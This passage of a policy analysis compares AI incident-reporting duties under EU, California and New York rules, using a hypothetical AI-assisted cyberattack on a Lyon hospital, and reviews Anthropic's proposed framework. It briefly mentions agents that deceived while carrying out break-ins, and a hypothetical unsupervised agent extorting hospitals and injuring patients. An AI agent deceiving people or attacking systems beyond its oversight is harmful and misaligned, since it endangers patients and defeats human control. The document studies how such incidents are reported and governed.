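Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a criminal uses a hosted model to break into a hospital in Lyon. The model's developer is a large company in San Francisco that sells its services in New York and has signed the EU code. The criminal directs every step himself. He steals 40,000 patient records and locks the appointment system, which the hospital restores from backups four days later. The attack costs the hospital €10 million, but no patient is hurt. On 20 April, the French police tell the developer that the criminal used its model.

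The developer owes no report in California or New York. The damage is far below $1 billion, and a person was in charge throughout.

In the EU, the developer probably has to report within five days, because its model contributed to a cyberattack. The two-day deadline doesn't apply, because it requires an irreversible disruption and the appointment system was restored. The five days start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so the report is due on 25 April, 55 days after the attack. The initial report has to cover the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. An analysis of the causes, including what the criminal typed, can follow later. If he used an account with a zero-retention agreement, the developer may have to report that it has no record of what he typed.

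The word "probably" appears above because the code doesn't define a "serious" breach precisely. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. The developer could argue that the breach wasn't serious enough, or that the criminal would have got in without its model. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes a group of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is supposed to make companies apply the code consistently. This group could leave developers less room to make such arguments.

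Suppose the hospital also has to divert an ambulance and the patient dies. The EU gives ten days to report a death, but the five-day deadline for the cyberattack comes first. The developer still doesn't have to report anything in California or New York, because one death is far below the threshold of 50 and the model wasn't out of control, since it did what its user asked. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

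The state laws would apply if the criminal told an agent to extort hospitals and left it unsupervised, and the agent shut down systems at 30 of them, seriously injuring 60 patients. If the developer learned all this on 20 April, it would have to report to New York by 23 April, to the EU by 25 April and to California by 5 May. But its lawyers might argue that these were 30 separate incidents with two injuries each. The lawyers might also argue that there was meaningful human oversight if the criminal had approved each target, as GTG-1002's operators did.

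Based on the published facts, most of the misuse in earlier sections would fall below the states' reporting thresholds. The break-ins by OpenAI's own agents also physically injured nobody, so whether they had to be reported would depend mainly on whether the agents' deception had materially increased a catastrophic risk. Because the California and New York laws are about disasters, reports filed under them will include little of the ordinary misuse that could teach researchers how to prevent disasters.

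None of these reporting duties includes telling the hospital, which may never learn what else the criminal was planning.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, which would be more relevant if the attacker had tampered with an AI system that decides which emergency patients to treat first. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the usual deadline is 15 days, or 10 if the incident may have caused a death. In sectors that already have equivalent rules, the draft guidance would limit this duty to violations of fundamental rights and leave other incidents to the existing rules.

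### Sharing information voluntarily

When no law requires a report, other companies and governments learn of an attack only if somebody decides to tell them. Developers already share such information. For example, Anthropic shared indicators from the GTG-1002 campaign and warned about the virologists' platform.

Sharing information between AI developers helps most when an attacker spreads his work across several of them. Suppose four developers each review an account after 20 suspicious requests, and a criminal sends ten to each. None of them reviews his accounts. If they could compare records and see that the same server address appears in all 40 requests, any one of them would have reason to investigate.

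Casper and Mindermann call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, and for companies to share information even with competitors where necessary. They argue that companies can often share much of what they learn from safety research with little or no competitive disadvantage. This is more plausible for a criminal's server address than for a list of ways around a company's own safeguards, which competitors could use to win customers as well as to improve their security.

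Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly passed on the name of the exiled journalist from the earlier example, she could lose access to every major model at once. Companies could reduce this risk by limiting routine sharing to technical traces, such as server addresses.

### Anthropic's plan for developers and governments

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes both duties for developers and public spending on resilience. The spending matters because rules for a few large companies can't stop attackers from using models that those companies don't control. Casper and Mindermann made resilience a separate part of their research agenda for a similar reason, after a growing number of incidents showed that prevention wasn't enough.

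The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The companies would also have to earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test their models for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, so penalties would no longer be tiny.

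Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report incidents. That matches California's deadline but is five times as long as that of New York, whose law Hochul had signed three months earlier. The proposal sensibly adds a requirement to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was injured. Its other triggers are close to California's, so it wouldn't require a report on the first Lyon attack and probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report GTG-1002.

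Anthropic proposes a new government threat-intelligence function to deal with ordinary misuse. It would combine what developers learn from monitoring abuse with government reports and the traces that investigators collect after break-ins. In the clinic example, it could have matched the foreign server address across several organisations' records. Anthropic also wants legal protection for developers that share threat intelligence, user-vetting methods, and data on attempts to get around safeguards. For biological threats, it proposes two-way channels with governments and exemptions from antitrust law, because competitors that exchange information can be accused of collusion.

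The plan also encourages companies to keep data for a short time so that the new function can analyse it. That could conflict with the zero-retention agreements Anthropic offers some customers. The framework doesn't specify which should take precedence.

Much of the proposed spending would help organisations like the hospital in Lyon. Governments would pay for engineers and shared security centres for regional hospitals, water utilities and other operators that can't afford their own. The work would start with basics such as listing equipment, installing patches and disconnecting machinery from the internet where possible. Anthropic also wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports, each in under seven days. That would help with a backlog that Anthropic's own models have contributed to. Other proposals include a reserve of control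 equipment for power and water companies, and a funded programme to replace systems that no longer receive updates.

For biology, the plan includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for unknown pathogens, and stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers. These measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so they could be worth the money even if AI never contributes to a biological attack.

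Anthropic gives no total cost and describes the proposals as priorities for experts to develop further. It would benefit from some of them, because it sells AI tools for finding and repairing flaws, and governments would pay for more of that work. But funding patches for hospital computers is useful whoever supplies the tools, and the patches also protect against attackers that no AI company has noticed.

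### Secrecy, liability and paperwork

One objection to the reporting laws is that the public bears the risks but can't read the reports. California's legislators reply that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. This is a good reason for secrecy while an attack is under way or a flaw is unfixed, but a much weaker one five years later. Incident reports could become public after a delay, as the details of software flaws already do.

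Anonymised summaries are a poor substitute because there are few large AI developers. If a summary mentioned one theft of model weights and only one company had replaced its security chief that year, readers would guess which company it was. To prevent this, the state might have to make the summary too vague for anyone to learn from. California officials can also send reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies.

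Companies also worry that an honest report could be used against them in court. A developer that reports its model's role in the Lyon attack may give the hospital a reason to sue. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm adds that this has yet to be tested in practice. New York's law creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations, and it lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. Neither provision rules out an ordinary lawsuit over the damage. In its framework, Anthropic also opposes giving companies immunity merely for following federal rules. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the report itself from use as evidence but leave the hospital free to prove its case by other means.

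Fear of liability could also discourage companies from investigating. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records may never have to report. New York partly addresses this problem because its deadline also starts when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The European Commission's code goes further and calls for signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. However, none of these sources would have alerted OpenAI to the Medicare breach.

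The remaining complaint is about paperwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as another unique state standard, and points to its 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days. But the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators had already narrowed the definitions in California's law, SB 53, and simplified its disclosure requirements. Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, if one exists.

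The state reports are short. A developer must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and say whether it involved internal use of a model. Because the thresholds are so high, most developers may never file one.

The EU's lower threshold could create far more work. If one in ten of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study had led to a serious breach in Europe, the company would have had to file 83 initial reports for that year. Two updates and a final report for each would bring the total to more than 330 documents. The code lets companies combine reports of similar incidents that occur close together, which would reduce that number. The AI Office would still need enough staff to read the reports and notice when two companies were describing the same attacker.
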